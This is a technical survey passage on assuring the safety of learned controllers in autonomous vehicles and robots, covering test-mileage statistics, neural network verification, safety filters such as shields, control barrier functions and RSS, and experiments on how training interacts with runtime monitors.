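A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion further hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first. Stronger conclusions require evidence from outside the test. A good development method provides some, but less than engineers tend to assume. If all eight of a company's earlier products met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of doing so.

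### Test miles and prior evidence

Road vehicles face a weaker requirement, because they are compared with human drivers. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to show that a fleet causes no more injuries than human drivers do.

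Kalra and Paddock called the longer distances "an impossible proposition" for testing before release. Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lists about 221 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a total of 271 million. However, Waymo's taxis drove these miles after release, so the miles could not have informed the decision to release them. The 275-million-mile figure also assumes that nobody died and that the vehicle never changed.

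Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much earlier evidence can contribute. They ask assessors for one judgement, the probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal ε. In their example ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Many different sets of beliefs are consistent with this one number, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without deaths, this means assuming that the car's true death rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or only just worse than the rate p that the assessors want to rule out. The required distance is then approximately

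$$n = \frac{1}{p - \varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

where 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. To show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, assessors who start out 90% confident in the goal need 69 million miles without a death. Assessors who start out 10% confident need 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The formula also shows how much work the prior judgement does. At θ = 95% the required distance is zero, and the case for the car rests entirely on evidence from before the road test.

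Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a monitor and fallback simple enough to verify by conventional methods. If the monitor's verification justifies 90% confidence, the monitor could reduce the testing needed as well as the number of accidents.

A death during the test sharply increases the mileage required. By the formula above, assessors with 90% prior confidence need about 190 million miles without a death to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. It rises because the least favourable beliefs now include a car so safe that a death would be almost inconceivable. A death is therefore strong evidence against that possibility and in favour of the unsafe one.

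After a software update, the new version can need more test miles than the old one did. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs about 19 million miles of its own if assessors are 99% sure that it is no worse, but 170 million if they are only 80% sure. It can need more because assessors had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, whereas they believe only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Because retraining can add errors, 99% confidence may be hard to justify for a learned controller.

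### Testing the parts and multiplying

Testing the controller and monitor separately and multiplying the results looks attractive when the alternative is billions of test hours. Suppose engineers run the controller alone for 30,000 hours without a hazard, which supports a claim of at most one hazard per 10,000 hours. They also stage 300,000 hazards for the monitor, which catches them all, supporting a claim that it misses at most one in 100,000. Multiplying these rates gives at most one accident per billion hours. If each staged hazard takes a minute, the tests take 35,000 hours in total instead of 3 billion.

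The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's failures. Suppose one in a hundred of the controller's hazards occurs in glare that also blinds the monitor, and the staged hazards included no such glare. The vehicle would then have at least one accident per million hours, a thousand times the claimed rate, even though both sets of test results were accurate.

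Butler and Finelli use an example to show how much a system's estimated reliability depends on whether its programs fail independently. Three programs run once per second and vote on each output, and each program fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the group has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they are not, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

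Testing the parts together can expose strong dependence between them, but showing that the dependence is weak enough for a one-in-a-billion claim takes about as long as testing the whole system directly. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, single programs fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of joint testing would probably reveal no shared failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is about 300 times too low.

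The monitor's own miss rate is also hard to measure. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that, to find out, engineers must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that records only the total of four errors is equally consistent with four missed hazards or none. They found that even deliberately cautious ways of using such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims.

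Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not need this assumption, but using it depends on formal proof, because no number of staged hazards can establish that a monitor is perfect.

### Proofs about the network itself

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that no test would reach. The best-known proofs about a learned controller concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. This was too large for much aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores four possible turns (weak or strong, left or right) and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

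Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are positive, the calculation is linear and standard methods can solve it. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the desired property, using an extension of the simplex method for linear equations and inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). During the search it lets units temporarily break their rule, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into positive and zero cases only for units that keep breaking the rule after being corrected. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

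Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For 42 of the networks, it proved that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advice when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing, within set ranges of distance and speed. Other properties were false for some networks, and the search then produced a specific encounter that violated the property. A few searches ran out of time.

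None of these properties covers the most important requirement, that the aircraft do not collide. Meeting it depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks' advice and the aircraft's motion together. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision. These collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs, which covered only single pieces of advice.

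A proof about a network may also not hold when the network runs on a computer, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used this rounding to construct altered images that a network misclassified, although a verifier had certified that alterations of that size would not change its classification.

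Later tools handle far larger networks than Reluplex could. α,β-CROWN won the annual international competition for neural network verifiers each year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates upper and lower limits for each layer's outputs and, when these limits are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Such tools can check image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for local robustness, the narrow property that small changes to one particular image do not change the answer. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that these methods could handle only a limited number of neurons or changeable inputs, while modern networks may have billions of neurons.

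Besides size, another obstacle is that a proof needs a mathematical definition of the inputs it covers. In the lorry example, a verifier might prove that the network still detects the lorry in one photograph if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%, but low sun changes many pixels by much more. A proof about all lorries in glare would need a mathematical definition of all the images that show a lorry in glare, which nobody can write.

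Conventional software can be formally specified, but proving that it meets its specification can take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Reducing this work would make it practical to verify more software like seL4, but it would not provide the formal definition of a lorry needed to verify a learned controller that must recognise one.

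### Proofs about the layer around the controller

Engineers can leave the network unverified and instead prove properties of a layer that filters its commands. This approach builds on the Simplex architecture, but several versions of the layer intervene earlier or more gently than a single switch to a backup controller.

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) applied shields to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Designers first write a simplified model with a finite number of states and treat the surroundings as an opponent that may make any move the model allows. They remove every state that already breaks the safety rule. Then they remove every state in which the controller has no action certain to avoid the removed states, and repeat this step until there are no more states to remove. In operation, the shield permits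 only actions that keep the system within the remaining states.

For instance, suppose a car moves a whole number of cells per step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is travelling at three cells per step and is six cells from a lorry. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will be three cells away, and even maximum braking will then move it two cells and then one, into the lorry. The shield therefore forces the car to slow down at once, although the crash would not happen until the third step. From seven cells away, the shield would let the car keep its speed for one more step.

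Real cars do not move in cells, and a model with many speeds and positions soon has too many states to list. Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed the method for tasks such as adaptive cruise control in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The designer chooses a function h of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows a command u only if

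$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If the network's command breaks the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

For a car that is d metres from a stopped lorry, travelling at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

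$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

Working out ḣ and rearranging the inequality gives an upper limit on the acceleration u:

$$u \le 6\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 25 metres per second, h is 98 at 150 metres from the lorry, and the network may accelerate the car by up to 5.7 metres per second squared. At 100 metres, h is 48 and the limit is −0.25, so the car must already brake slightly. At 60 metres it must brake at 5.05, and at 52 metres, where h reaches zero, it must brake at the full 6. The basic Simplex logic would do nothing before 52 metres and then brake as hard as possible. Full braking always satisfies the inequality while h is at least zero, so the filter always has a permissible command.

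Other traffic moves, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) adds a rule for that. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. For a car at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the braking that it promises to achieve, and b_max is the hardest that the front car can brake. The formula supposes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates until it reacts. At any shorter distance the rear car must brake at b_min or harder.

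With both cars at 25 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8, the safe distance is 23 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a stationary lorry, the last term is zero and the distance is 62 metres.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the rule for motion along a lane. Their model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the car's limits while the distance is safe, so the proof holds for every controller that obeys the rule, including a learned one. The proof works by showing that the point where the rear car could stop always remains behind the point where the front car could stop. They then translated the verified model into executable code in a way that preserves the proof.

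They also used a method called ModelPlex to derive monitors from the model. Each monitor checks whether the change between two successive measurements of the vehicle fits the model. For example, a car that should be braking at 6 metres per second squared might slow from 25 to only 24.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second. It is then braking at only 4 metres per second squared, so the proof no longer applies to this road and the monitor raises an alarm. Most of the mathematical work is done in advance, so the vehicle's computer only has to insert the measurements into a formula.

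The layer can also require the network to supply a safe plan before it acts. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) require the main controller to propose a series of future commands at each step. The assurance mechanism simulates the series and accepts the next command only if the series leads safely to a state from which a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It stores the accepted series. If the next proposal fails the check, the mechanism carries out the stored series and then hands control to the backup permanently. The main controller can therefore leave the backup's safe region, which the classic Simplex logic would not allow, as long as an accepted series leads back to it. Abate and colleagues proved that this scheme keeps the system safe forever for any rule whose violations become definite after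 a finite time, which includes "never hit anything" but not "eventually arrive".

### What the guarantees assume

All these proofs are conditional. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that better techniques would make errors in proofs rarer, but that a more basic problem would remain, because a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment rather than the product in the real world.

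The description includes the vehicle's dynamics. Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, but the filter still assumes 6. If the car reaches the edge of the supposedly safe states at 25 metres per second, it is 52 metres from the lorry but needs 78 to stop, and it hits the lorry at 14 metres per second. A ModelPlex monitor would detect the weak braking, but only once braking had begun. Designers can protect against this by assuming weak braking in all conditions, but the car must then keep longer gaps in dry weather. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers in other fields routinely add such margins and that software rarely offers an equivalent. This assumption is one of the easier ones to protect because braking is a physical quantity.

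The RSS distance also depends on how other vehicles behave. The 23 metres in the example assumes that the car ahead slows by at most 8 metres per second every second. If that car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the car behind hits it at about 21 metres per second, even though it kept the proven distance. A larger b_max would allow for harder stops, but allowing for an instant stop would require 62 metres behind every car at this speed, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

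The proofs also assume that the measured state is correct. If the system overestimates the distance to the lorry by 10 metres, it begins its emergency stop 10 metres too late and hits the lorry at 11 metres per second. A margin works here too if the error has a known limit. If the error is known to be at most 10 metres, the designers can subtract 10 metres from every measured distance.

The fallback must be able to do what the proof assumes. Abate and colleagues define a backup controller as one that can keep issuing safe commands indefinitely from every state in its region. For a car near a stopped lorry, this might mean braking and staying still. On a motorway, a car stopped in its lane is dangerous, so designers would need a fallback that can do more, such as pull onto the hard shoulder, or they would need to argue that stopping is acceptable.

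Finally, the proven property has to cover the danger, which the ACAS Xu proofs of individual advice did not. Under RSS, when two cars travel in the same direction, the rear car is responsible for keeping its distance. The front car can therefore obey the rule and still cause a collision by braking hard for a false alarm, and the driver behind would be blamed. Strauss and Mitsch's proof concerns two cars and shows that the rear car will not hit the front one if the rear car obeys the rule, so the front car's braking would not violate the proven property.

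### When perception is learned

Learned perception makes the measured state less reliable, even though the equations of braking still hold and the brakes still work. A margin of 10 metres can absorb an error of 10 metres, but neither a control barrier function nor the Simplex logic helps if the network misses the lorry altogether. The filter's value for d is then the distance to something farther away or the limit of the sensors' range, so h is large and every command the network is likely to choose satisfies the inequality. A ModelPlex monitor would not raise an alarm either, because the lorry is missing from both measurements it compares, and an empty road that stays empty is consistent with the model.

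The safety property "Keep at least 62 metres from a stationary vehicle" is also precise only if something can identify stationary vehicles. Jackson and colleagues observe that RSS systems use the car's full perception system for this. That system is probably too complex to verify, so the machine-checked proof covers only a small part of what has to work correctly.

One way to handle perception errors is to measure how large they can be and build that limit into the filter. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) did this in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They tightened the filter's safety inequality by an amount that depends on the largest possible measurement error, and tested the result on a simulated Segway. The approach suits networks that estimate a continuous quantity, such as a position or an angle, with modest errors.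 It helps little when a network misses an object, because the distance error is then as large as the sensor's range.

In Jackson and colleagues' proposal, the controller selects sensor readings for the monitor to check, so the main perception system does not have to be trusted. The controller submits the readings and its proposed action in a certificate, and the sensors sign the readings electronically so that the controller cannot invent any. To continue at full speed, it must supply lidar points that cover the whole width of the path densely enough, each showing that a laser beam travelled at least the required distance without obstruction. A network that has overlooked a lorry cannot supply these points, because the lorry reflects the beams aimed at that part of the path. In snow, the controller can use sophisticated software to choose beams that passed between the snowflakes.

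Jackson and colleagues implemented the lidar version on a race car and formally verified the check. They also designed certificates for lane-following from camera images, but had not verified them. The scheme still depends on the lidar itself, and it suits questions that can be settled from a few raw readings, such as whether the path is clear, but not whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

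Bensalem and colleagues propose a third approach, in which engineers accept statistical guarantees for learned components and calculate what these imply for the whole vehicle. Engineers would estimate how often perception errors exceed the limit that the filter can tolerate, and the proof would cover the rest of the time. This makes the assumption explicit, but the rule of three again limits what testing can show. If 30,000 hours of testing reveal no perception error beyond the limit, engineers can claim only that such errors occur at most once per 10,000 hours. The proof then guarantees safety except during up to one unprotected episode per 10,000 hours. To claim that fewer than one in 100,000 of those episodes ends in an accident, engineers would again have to show that the controller and the perception system rarely fail together.

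## Experiments on how training a controller affects its monitor

The earlier example of clear light and low sun used invented figures to show how a monitor's coverage could fall as its controller improves. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in a simulated car. Other researchers have trained controllers with the monitor switched on, or used the monitor's alarms as training data.

### A simulated driver at five stages of training

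Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Their controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and saved a copy at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that stayed the same throughout. It detected objects ahead with a lidar, which the controller did not use. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object, and triggered emergency braking when the remaining distance became too short.

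Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 test trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both.

The car first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They counted any earlier alarm as false and did not let it slow the car, because the delay might have kept the car from meeting the hazard, and the test would then not have shown whether the monitor could prevent the crash. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that the braking prevented.

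From stage 1 to stage 2, the results matched the simple model in which coverage stays constant. In default traffic, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km, coverage stayed at 76%, and the monitored car's crash rate fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per km. At stages 3 and 4, the controller was somewhat worse than at stage 2. At stage 5, it was better without the monitor than at any earlier stage, but the monitored car crashed more often than at stage 2.

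| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often at stage 5 than at stage 2. But the share of crashes the monitor missed rose from 25% to 40%, a factor of 1.6, so the monitored car crashed about 18% more often (0.74 × 1.6 ≈ 1.18).

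Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 per km at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Without the monitor, the controller's crash rate fell from 0.60 to 0.42 per km, but the crashes that the monitor prevented fell by more, from 0.45 to 0.24 per km. On balance, the training after stage 2 removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented.

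The monitor still helped every version of the controller, and at stage 5 it prevented more than half of the crashes at all four traffic levels. Training also helped overall, since the monitored car crashed less often at stage 5 than at stage 1 at every level.

### How far the driving result can be trusted

Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each trip ended at its first crash, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes, and chance could move it by three or four percentage points. Coverage fell by much more than that, 14 to 19 points. The rise in monitored crashes is less certain. Chance could easily explain the 4% rise in default traffic and might explain even the 18% rise, although the rate went up at all four traffic levels.

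The controller was also very immature. Even its best version crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor. All five versions came from one training run. With a mature controller, the monitor's coverage might be steadier, or it might already have dropped before engineers first measured it. Terrosi and colleagues say their figures prove that the effect can occur, but they make no claim about how common it is. Nobody seems to have published a replication as of late 2026.

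The replay method may underestimate coverage at every stage. If the monitor raised an alarm three seconds before a crash and then stopped, the replay counted a false alarm and a missed crash, although braking at the alarm might have prevented the crash in a real car.

The monitor also could not cause a crash in this experiment, because its false alarms never triggered the brakes. The crash figures therefore probably overstate its benefit on a real road, perhaps substantially. In the two traffic levels with extra vehicles, the share of time steps with a false alarm doubled from 0.4% in stage 1 to 0.8% in stage 5. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is about one false alarm every 12 seconds.

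### Controllers trained with the monitor on

The controller in CARLA trained without its monitor. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether adding the monitor's alerts to the training would make coverage fall further. Other researchers have trained controllers with a monitor switched on, usually because trial and error can wreck a real machine. Most use the filter described earlier, which replaces each unsafe command with a safe one. But a controller whose unsafe commands never have bad consequences may not learn to avoid them.

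In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, some with a monitor and some without, to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They then tested each controller with the monitor on and off, and called it dependent if it did much worse with the monitor off.

In these experiments, controllers trained with a monitor sometimes became dependent on it. In one version of the docking task, such controllers docked in 92% of tests with the monitor on and 34% with it off. On the pendulum, the same kind of training produced no dependence. Controllers trained in the same way on the same task also differed in whether they became dependent, because of the random numbers used in training.

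Success rates do not always show the problem. Controllers trained with a different type of monitor docked almost as often with it off (83%) as with it on (85%). But the task had speed limits, one of which tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. With the monitor off, these controllers broke a limit in about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average approach. Other controllers, which had lost a little reward each time the monitor intervened during training, broke a limit in only about one step per approach and docked in 89% of tests.

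Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the monitor's corrected command as if the controller had chosen it, so that the controller would learn from the correction. This worked badly with one of their two training algorithms. The pendulum stayed up for all 200 steps of a test with the monitor on, but for only 65 on average with it off. Training without a monitor and penalising the controller for breaking safety limits gave the most consistent performance when the monitor was off. Developers who can tolerate crashes in simulation may therefore have little reason to switch the monitor on during training, unless they want the controller to learn to work with it.

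In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. They trained controllers to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal, using a filter based on a control barrier function. The penalty reduced the reward whenever the controller proposed a command that the filter would change. They tested each controller in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
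|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The controller trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than one trained without any protection. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal in an arena with one obstacle. With the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave high values inside the obstacle whenever the robot was facing the goal. The filter had kept the robot out of that area during training, so the network had no experience of collisions there.

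Guerrier and colleagues solved this by gradually removing the filter during training. At first, the robot carried out a blend of its own command and the filter's, and the filter's share then fell to zero. The robot learned to reach the goal first and to avoid the obstacle later. By the end, it hardly ever came close enough to the obstacle to activate the filter. When trained with a penalty but no filter, this robot learned neither skill, although a penalty worked well for Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different tasks and rewards, so a penalty that works for one controller may fail for another.

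The size of the penalty for corrections also matters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. With a small penalty, the drone scored 213 out of 250 with the filter on and 11 with it off. With a penalty 100 times larger, it scored 211 either way. However, every version sometimes broke the limits with the filter off, so the drone still needed the filter even when trained with the larger penalty.

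The figures from Yang and colleagues also partly answer the question about coverage. Controllers trained with only the filter failed in 61.3% of layouts with the filter off and 1.2% with it on, so the filter prevented about 98% of their failures. Adding the penalty cut these rates to 7.3% and 1.0%, so the filter then prevented about 86% of failures. Coverage fell as the controller improved, as it did in CARLA, but here the combined system was no worse. The difference between 1.2% and 1.0% is two layouts in 1,000, so it may be due to chance.

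Making the controller less dependent on the filter hardly improved safety while the filter was on, but it would greatly reduce failures if the filter broke down. If a fault disabled the filter in 1% of trips, the failure rate would rise from 1.2% to about 1.8% for the controller trained with only the filter, but only from 1.0% to 1.06% for the one trained with the penalty as well.

### Whether to keep the monitor in operation

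Some researchers use the filter only during training. Yang and colleagues did this with a humanoid robot, partly because a filter needs accurate measurements and computing power that such robots often lack. Without the filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. These demonstrations cannot show how rare failures are. In the group's simulated layouts, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even for the controller trained with both filter and penalty. *HULK* (2026) describes a humanoid trained in a similar way and states that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not cover the robot once the filter is removed.

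Others argue that a controller trained with a filter should keep that filter in operation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that training with a perfect filter does not reduce final performance, as long as the same filter stays on in operation. A perfect filter here is one that blocks every command that could lead to an unavoidable failure and changes no others. The controller can therefore still learn any safe way of doing the task, including the best one. It may also output unsafe commands, but these do no harm because the filter always replaces them.

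The proof that dependence is harmless assumes a perfect filter, but engineers usually have to approximate one for complex machines. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. One simulated the next few moments and allowed a command only if the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. It prevented every violation in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter. With both filters, the car's final performance was at least as good as with controllers trained without one. But a controller that depends on the second kind of filter will send it more unsafe commands, and some will get through.

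Training with the filter on can also make the two work better together. A controller trained without the filter may repeatedly approach a limit and be corrected, which makes the machine move jerkily. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a drone trained without the filter or any penalty scored 222 on its own, but only 200 with the filter on. With suitable penalties, drones trained with the filter scored up to 214 with it on. In real flights, training with the filter raised the score by up to 20%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports a similar advantage for robots that compete against opponents. Robots trained with the filter learn tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions, and the paper calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation.

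It can be hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from training with the monitor and how much from leaving it on afterwards. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the monitor's interventions and the penalty for them. One measure of position error then roughly doubled for a simulated cart balancing a pole, from 2.95 to 5.81, and tripled for a simulated drone, from 2.33 to 6.99. The monitor and penalty therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether they improved what the controllers learned or whether the monitor was correcting the controllers' mistakes during the test. Hamilton and colleagues separated these two effects by testing every controller with the monitor on and off.

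Hamilton and colleagues reran published comparisons between safe training methods and ordinary ones. Many of the comparisons had given the safe method an advantage, such as easier starting positions or more careful tuning. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Repairing a controller from the monitor's alarms

Developers can also use alarms to train the controller further, since each alarm marks a situation that the controller handles badly. The neural Simplex design described earlier retrained its learned controller after each takeover by the trusted controller. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, developed a method that needs neither a trusted controller nor a mathematical model of the vehicle.

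It applies to a controller that comes with a safety certificate. Here the certificate is a second neural network that computes a number B for each state of the vehicle. B must be zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is not negative, it must also satisfy

$$\dot{B} + B \ge 0$$

This is the earlier inequality for control barrier functions, with α equal to 1. If all three conditions held everywhere, the controller would be provably safe. Training pushes both networks towards meeting the conditions but does not guarantee that they do, so Yu and colleagues search for violations and repair them:

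1. They take a controller and certificate that an existing method has already trained together.
2. They run the vehicle in simulation from many random starting states and record its state every tenth of a second.
3. At each recorded state, the monitor checks whether the vehicle is in an unsafe state or breaks any of the three conditions. It estimates the rate of change of B from two successive records.
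4. They collect the states that the monitor flagged and retrain both networks on them, with a penalty for every condition that the networks still break.
5. They repeat the process until the monitor finds no more violations.

A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the vehicle could break a condition or become unsafe, so it can flag a state before either happens.

The main test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones. Before retraining, the drone stayed out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining it on 548 states flagged by the predictive monitor raised this to 99.13%. A basic monitor that flagged only states that were already unsafe supplied more data, 878 states, but retraining on those raised the rate to only 96.61%. This is probably because a drone in an unsafe state has often made its mistake some time earlier, while the predictive monitor can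 flag states in which a different command would still help. With one choice of settings, the predictive monitor flagged only 146 states, and retraining on them raised the rate to 99.06%.

The repair also improved the certificate, whose inequality held 91% of the time afterwards, up from 45%, but this was still not a proof. In a second test, with a simulated ship on a busy river, the controller was already safe almost all the time, so the researchers repaired only the certificate. Two rounds of repair, using 15,000 and 20,000 runs, greatly reduced the number of violations.

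Yu and colleagues say the method could in principle make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. The evidence comes from two simulated vehicles, and the drone's results are averages over 50 test runs.

The experiments had no fallback, so they did not measure coverage, but the drone's results suggest that coverage could fall here too. After the repair with the first monitor, B was zero or positive 100% of the time, which should mean that the drone was never in an unsafe state, but it was in one 0.87% of the time. A monitor that raised an alarm only when B was negative would have missed all of these unsafe states. Before the repair, B was negative 13% of the time, so the same monitor would have raised some alarms. The full monitor also checks the inequality, which the drone still broke 9% of the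 time after the repair, but the published averages do not show whether those alarms coincided with real danger.

Retraining a controller on its monitor's alarms tends to remove only the failures that the monitor can detect, so a low number of alarms afterward is weak evidence of safety. Developers can check for the remaining failures with a second monitor, preferably one with different sensors, whose alarms they never use for training.

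## Experiments on detectors that predict a controller's failures

The lidar monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment measured distances to objects and used no information about the network that was driving. Other detectors look for signs that the network itself is about to fail. Most experiments with these detectors include no fallback after the alarm, so they measure the detection rate, which is the share of failures that the detector flags, rather than coverage, which may be lower.

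### Reading the controller's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for robot arms that follow written instructions, such as putting a marker in a cup. The controllers are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They typically succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60% at new ones. The detector therefore has to work on tasks for which nobody has recorded any failures.

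To build it, the researchers ran the robots many times and labelled each run a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. At every time step t they recorded e_t, a list of numbers from the controller's last layer. They then trained a small network g to turn each list into a single number, and added these numbers up over the run:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

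The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training increased the score s_t in failed runs and decreased it in successful ones. At runtime, the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

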